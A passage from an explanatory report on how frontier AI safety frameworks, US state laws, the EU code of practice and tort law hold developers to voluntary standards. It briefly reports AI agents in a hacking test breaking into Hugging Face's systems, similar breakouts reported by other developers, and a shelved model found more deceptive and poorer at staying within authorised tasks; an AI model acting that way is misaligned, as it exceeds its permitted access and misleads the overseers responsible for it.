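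Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy also gives the reason that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic made it openly. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the rewrite removed the promise before the company had to keep it.

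Outside reviewers have been critical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades cover more than the frameworks, and the institute wants stricter regulation, but the ranking provides a comparison that the companies do not. A later review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April 2026 changes but found the section on governance thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement.

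Keeping a commitment also takes staff. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest threshold?

The clearest test of a framework so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and the framework required it to "halt further development" until it did.

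That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The company's next steps can be set against the framework's wording:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
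| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused many Astra workloads but continued some training and testing in environments that met its new security rules.

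OpenAI can argue that it complied, because it had decided what safeguards to require by the time it concluded, on 1 September, that Astra was Critical. A critic can answer that the company wrote the missing standard while the model was on hold, then decided on its own that the model met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI had other layers of protection for the rest, but nobody outside the company could say whether 91.5 per cent was enough, because the 2025 framework contained no figure to compare it with.

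Even so, the framework seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior. The company disclosed an unwelcome finding, delayed valuable work and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) told users on the day of release that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI would have had less to explain if it had not published a threshold.

The new safeguards also used a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much as the activity it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because OpenAI's figure covers only the monitored use of its models.

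OpenAI also announced it would revise the framework. By late September it wanted developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines and says the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

### Have companies given up anything else?

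OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

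OpenAI's decision to give up a nearly finished product is better evidence than a published promise. The delay was short, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But the public learned of the failed tests from OpenAI and the press, and cannot know about any model that failed a test and went on sale anyway.

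Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

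A six-week delay sets a company back when its competitors release new models every few months. But it is weaker evidence that frameworks bind companies, because Anthropic's current policy requires delays only in the two narrow situations described above. The delay looks more like a choice that the company's leaders made freely and could freely reverse.

### What can the US government test?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that works with developers to test frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

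Such access can reveal things that a published framework cannot. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI still depends on the companies' cooperation, because the agreements are voluntary and do not let it block a release. The federal framework of June 2026 is also voluntary, so a developer that declines to follow it breaks no law. CAISI is more like a visiting safety engineer than like FHWA, which can refuse a design exception.

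### Should companies write their own standards?

The best argument for voluntary standards is that they can be revised quickly. Anthropic revised its policy five times in just over four months of 2026, while FHWA took more than three years to adopt the 2018 Green Book. Some of the revisions fixed real problems. In July, for example, Anthropic clarified what would happen if AI tools were speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. A regulation with the old wording might have kept the ambiguity for years.

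The companies also know things that nobody else does. Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress, which no outside committee has, to judge whether AI is accelerating AI research. OpenAI could redesign its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident because its staff ran the systems that had failed. A public body would first have had to learn how those systems worked.

However, the company that writes the standard also pays to meet it. Every month of delay costs revenue and may let a competitor move ahead. AASHTO's members have a similar conflict of interest, but no single state can rewrite the Green Book when a project runs late, the way a developer can rewrite its own framework.

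The lack of a common measure makes the conflict harder to see. All three companies watch for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, but they define it differently:

- OpenAI has two tests for its Critical level. One is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The other is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.
- Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation, or for models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost.
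- Google DeepMind's first threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number attached.

If AI tripled the pace of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. The public would hear that only one company had reached a dangerous level, even if their models were equally capable.

The Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, made a similar point about Astra. It praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had defined the scale and its "Critical" threshold and had also done the assessment. Anthropic largely accepts this criticism of the system. It writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could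 do this voluntarily in the meantime.

OpenAI has pledged to develop shared standards with other developers, with or without government support. Shared standards would let outsiders compare companies' test results, but the results would be no more trustworthy if each company still ran and graded its own tests.

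## Which laws give voluntary frontier AI standards legal force?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. None of them names a standard that a framework must meet. The European Union instead lets developers use an official code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act, and Texas gives some protection to companies that follow guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating.

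### How California turns a company's promises into duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

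The words "comply with" matter most because they let the state's Attorney General sue a developer that breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risks of models that only its own staff use.

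That phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to giving outside standards legal force. The bill does not define any of the three terms or mention NIST or ISO, and it requires developers only to describe their approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably comply by listing the standards it consulted and explaining which parts it used.

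The Federal Highway Administration has to cite the Green Book by title, date and edition, so everyone knows which text is binding, even when that text is old. California avoided outdated editions, but its Attorney General has little to measure a developer's framework against except the developer's own words.

SB 53 also leaves developers to decide what level of danger, if any, would make them stop, how much detail their frameworks need, and when they have changed a model enough to need a new safety report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists some of the choices California still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports.

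A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time without official approval, though it must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its broad commitment to pause development would be lawful under this rule if the company published the new text with its reasons. By contrast, a city that has adopted NACTO's guide by ordinance needs another council vote to drop it.

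Two further provisions make a framework harder to ignore. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. Staff are often the only people who can tell whether a test was thorough, so this protection may help expose broken promises more than the published documents do.

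One mechanism in SB 53 resembles incorporation by reference, but it covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are about as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead, and failing to meet the document's requirements then violates California law. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own could therefore become binding on a developer that chooses to follow it.

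### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original version was stricter than SB 53. It required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A court or regulator could have applied that test to a release even if the company had followed its own framework.

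Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the original text with one that mostly follows California's.

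Hochul's objection has some merit, because a company cannot easily predict which risks a court will call unreasonable. The amended act solves this problem by removing the general test and leaving each company to write its own, but it is no more specific about safety.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. He told reporters that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," the Daily Herald reported.

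| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish and follow a framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
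| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's main addition is a regulator. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules to implement the act. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. It might be able to require developers to report in a common format, which would make their frameworks easier to compare. The act does not expressly let it set a limit on risk. Large developers must also file a statement with the office, renew it every two years, and share its operating costs.

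The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

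NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks whether the company kept its own commitments. A developer with weak commitments could pass every year. Still, the audit addresses a gap in California, where the Attorney General has to learn of a broken commitment from public documents, employees or an investigation.

It may be hard to find enough qualified auditors by 2028. The Illinois act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditing the safety of frontier models is a new field. An earlier version of California's bill would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53*. Whoever writes the first widely used method for these audits will influence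 what the Illinois law means in practice, much as CROW's handbooks determine what Dutch road inspectors record.

Illinois also goes further than the other two states in accepting federal rules as a substitute. A developer can satisfy the whole act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, but the document must require equivalent outside audits. The voluntary federal framework of June 2026, under which companies can give the government early access to their models, would probably not qualify.

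A separate Illinois bill, which does not appear to have become law, would have given legal effect to the EU's voluntary code of practice. A developer would have counted as complying with part of the bill if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article that provides for the code.

California and Illinois both bar local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. NACTO's street design guides spread because individual cities could adopt them before their states did, but cities in these two states cannot do the same with AI safety standards.

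### Does SB 53 only write existing practice into law?

The California legislature conceded part of this criticism in SB 53 itself, where it found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". New York's act contains almost the same finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks well before SB 53 passed, and their system cards count as the reports that SB 53 requires when a company releases a model.

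Critics also point to what the legislature removed. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 as a narrower replacement. The committee's analysis lists further cuts that legislators made to SB 53 to meet opposition:

- They removed the independent audits.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
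- They took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while business groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can escape a commitment by publishing a new policy, and that the law has no good way to keep up with the technology. It wants a federal law that lets agencies set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best of the industry's own commitments, and then hold companies to them. That would be closer to how FHWA adopts the Green Book.

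Defenders reply that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people unprotected. In their view, SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, makes the same case under the slogan "trust, but verify". (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives incident reports.)

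California's experience with bike lanes supports the defenders' caution, because the state made mistaken advice binding and its cities could not depart from it until 2014. If a state had required a fixed set of tests for AI models in 2023, developers might now have to run tests whose results are uninformative for the latest models.

But the critics are right that disclosure is only useful if someone can verify it, and California dropped the audits that would have helped do so. Ziosi and colleagues also consider SB 53 insufficient. They call it a "critical first step" and want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

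Under SB 53, the state can take a company to court for breaking commitments in its own safety framework. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI decided to restart a large training run before it had reached its conclusion about Astra. Before SB 53, a critic could only have complained. If the rule on halting development forms part of OpenAI's framework under the act, the Attorney General could have asked a court to decide whether the company had complied. OpenAI would have had a good defence, because under the framework it could judge for itself which safeguards were enough.

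This duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise in vague terms that are hard to break, because breaking a precise commitment can lead to a penalty. Anthropic dropped its broad commitment to pause in the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but any company's lawyers would now notice the risk in a firm promise. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may slightly limit how vague companies can be.

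### What happened in the law's first year?

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The law is less than a year old, and incident reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

The first serious test of California's AI safety law showed a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later.

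An agent can break into another company's systems without triggering a report because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Legislators made this kind of gap more likely in September 2025, when they limited some categories to actual injury.

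Wiener blamed the narrowing and argued that California should have adopted his original bill, Pho reports. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had already disclosed such an incident and was changing its own monitoring, so the amendment would require fewer changes from OpenAI than from a competitor that had done neither. The amendment would still improve the law, because the next company to have such an incident might not disclose it.

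New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. Unless they amend it, the same hack would fall outside their laws too. AASHTO similarly spread its objections to paths beside roads by copying them from California's 1978 guide. Copying a law lets a developer prepare one framework for three states, but it also repeats the first state's mistakes before anyone has had time to find them.

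The threshold for covered models may be another weak point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, all from OpenAI or xAI. About fifteen more fell between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 10^26. The estimates probably miss some recent models because developers often keep the number of operations secret, which is also a problem for enforcement. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of "widely accepted national and international standards", but only the legislature can change them.

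### How the EU uses a code of practice

The EU's AI Act places four main duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack. CSIS points out that the act describes these duties broadly and does not specify how to comply. Those details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

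Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the act's duties either way. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means and may have to answer more questions from the Commission. Similarly, a Dutch road authority may depart from CROW's guidelines if it can justify its own solution.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Most of the leading Western developers chose the official method of showing compliance, which suggests that a voluntary document can attract wide support when the law behind it is binding.

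The code covers more than the American state laws do. It includes risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also sets different deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
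| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach can be reportable under this scheme even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face hack would have fitted it better than California's.

Third-party testing was one of the most disputed parts of the code. The final version requires outside evaluators unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Industry representatives argued that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both exemptions have a practical purpose, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

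The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. No fine under these powers is publicly known so far.

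This threat also makes the code more useful to developers. During the first year, signing it mainly showed good faith. Now a signatory has evidence ready if the Commission investigates, much as an engineer can show a court that a street followed the guide.

### What happens when the standards are late?

The AI Act lets companies use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. Unlike such a standard, the code does not give its signatories a presumption of conformity.

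Harmonised standards matter more immediately for what the act calls high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or banks decide on loans. The act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and subject to human oversight, but leaves the technical detail to standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by spring 2025, but they missed the deadline.

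The EU then postponed the duties. Systems such as hiring software had been due to comply by August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as lifts or toys, has until 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably prepare without the standards. The delay is fair to companies, especially small ones that cannot afford to work out the requirements alone.

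However, the people the law was meant to protect have to wait because the standards committees were slow. Companies send many of the experts who sit on those committees, so some of the people who would benefit from a delay also help decide how fast the work goes. This doesn't prove that they slowed it on purpose, and writing standards for a new technology is hard. The risk comes from making a public duty depend on when private committees finish their work.

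When the Federal Highway Administration's rulemaking falls behind, the old edition of the Green Book stays binding, so roads always have a standard, though it may be outdated. The EU had no earlier edition of its AI standards to fall back on.

The delay does not affect the duties on developers of frontier models. Those duties could start on time because the code took about a year to write and did not need approval as a European standard. The code gives companies less legal certainty than a standard would, but the Commission had something to enforce in August 2026.

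### Safe harbours that name the NIST framework

Texas has made compliance with voluntary guidance part of a legal defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI (a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised risk management framework.

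Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The act covered discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start until June 2026 to allow time to reconsider it.

These safe harbours reward companies for following guidance without requiring it. They may encourage a business to set up proper reviews, since doing so gives it a legal defence. But NIST's framework is closer to a design guide than to a checklist, so both sides could argue at length about whether a company had "substantially" complied with it. The protection also has limited relevance to frontier AI, because neither law was written mainly to prevent catastrophes.

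Both states' laws refer to the latest version of NIST's documents, which FHWA is not allowed to do with the Green Book. Referring to the latest version keeps the law up to date, but it also lets the federal government change the terms of a state's safe harbour. The White House has already told NIST to remove some subjects from its framework, and a later administration could as easily add demands that the Texas legislature would have rejected.

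### China's recommended standards

Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, but a company's permission to operate can still depend on a recommended standard. Providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI, which companies use to prepare for the assessment. A recommended national standard followed in 2025.

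The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds, which Western frameworks usually lack. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should. An assessor can check both numbers, which makes the standard easier to enforce but does not ensure that it measures the right danger. Many of the prohibited subjects are political, so a model could pass and still be capable of helping with a cyberattack.

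China may soon go further. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (ifeng, November 2026).

### Can the federal government override the states?

The Trump administration regards state AI laws as an obstacle to innovation and has tried to limit them. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years but dropped the idea. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

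An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Until one of those things happens, developers still have to comply. But the threat to funding may discourage other states from passing similar laws, just as a government can discourage bike lanes by refusing to pay for them.

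In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law that would replace "cumbersome" state rules with a lighter federal framework. A single law would spare developers from following different deadlines and definitions in each state, but so far the differences are small because New York and Illinois deliberately followed California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. CSIS argues that Congress could learn from the states' experiments before replacing them.

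More state laws may follow. By June 2026, Massachusetts was considering a bill similar to California's, and Michigan was considering one that would require outside audits. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, while stricter proposals failed. For example, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

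The administration's position shifted in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the government was considering an order requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. But the order Trump issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

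On 12 June, the government used a much stronger power by issuing an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models. It could therefore restrict a model almost immediately when it saw a threat to national security, even though no safety standard defined when a model was too dangerous.

### What might the new Congress do?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026). Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

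In the November essay that announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Under his proposals, the government could block a dangerous training run, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

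These proposals go well beyond SB 53, because a company could no longer decide alone whether it had done enough. The state laws also give nobody the power to block a training run, and instead provide for penalties after a violation.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" ("AI leaders beg", Axios, December 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The objection deserves attention because Anthropic could pay for inspectors and withstand delays that might ruin a smaller rival, and its staff would know the rules well if they had helped write them. A law could reduce this danger by applying only to the largest developers, as the state laws do, and by letting a public body choose the tests.

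Companies that have influenced the existing laws have more often kept the power to set their own standards than gained rules that shut out competitors. California's legislators removed audits and cut penalties in response to business opposition. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes as months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. However, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against the Illinois audits, so the largest developers do not always resist stricter rules.

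## Would courts hold AI developers to standards that no law requires?

Courts probably would, but mainly by treating the standards as evidence. If an AI system injures someone, a jury could compare what the developer did with its own safety framework, a competitor's precautions or NIST's guidance. No court is known to have decided whether departing from such a document makes a developer negligent, or to have ruled on liability for a catastrophe. The lawsuits so far mostly concern suicides, delusions and violence that the plaintiffs blame on chatbots.

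### How would a plaintiff use a voluntary standard?

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported American cases to see how courts use standards. Complying with a standard almost never decided a case, and breaching one was rarely enough to lose. The sample is small, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that ChatGPT helped them research and draft the article, but courts treat street design guides in much the same way.

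A plaintiff could cite a standard to show what a careful developer does. Jurors cannot judge whether a company trained and tested a model properly, so an expert witness might use NIST's framework to explain what competent testing involves. The developer could cite the same framework in its defence. Courts also consider who wrote a standard. In a Wisconsin case, the court noted doubts about whether the committee that wrote a standard was broadly representative. A plaintiff could raise the same doubt about guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers.

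A standard can also show that a precaution was feasible. The family of a teenager who died by suicide used similar reasoning in *Raine v. OpenAI*. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Another plaintiff might point to a safeguard in a competitor's framework. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts sometimes accept a later standard as evidence that a safer design was possible, but are wary of using it to show what the defendant knew at the time. This difference in timing will often matter for AI, because developers keep updating their models.

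Finally, a plaintiff could argue that the developer broke a promise. American courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that breaking it increased the risk. The victim of a cyberattack has probably never read the developer's safety framework, so they would have to show that breaking the promise made the attack more likely or more harmful.

California's SB 53 may help such plaintiffs, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to an article in Lawfare, courts often treat violating a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But Hurwitz and Lu found that courts are more likely to do this when a law requires something specific, such as using headlights at night. Because SB 53 leaves the specifics to developers, a court would probably treat a violation as evidence of negligence but not as proof.

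### What do legal scholars disagree about?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding frontier developers liable. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful it was. Voluntary standards matter more under negligence, because the court has to decide how careful the developer should have been.

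Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* starts from a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm. The duty can cover harm done by criminals. In 2008, for example, Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Judges sometimes limit the duty for policy reasons, and it is narrower for financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to those harms when a model behaves as a serious human wrongdoer would.

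Weil argues that negligence fails when a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing if the developer knew the risk was large, but less so if it had good reason to think the risk was small.

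They also disagree about causation. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which Weil considers difficult because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

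A developer might also blame a user who got round its safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this defence should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards.

#### What if the developer cannot pay?

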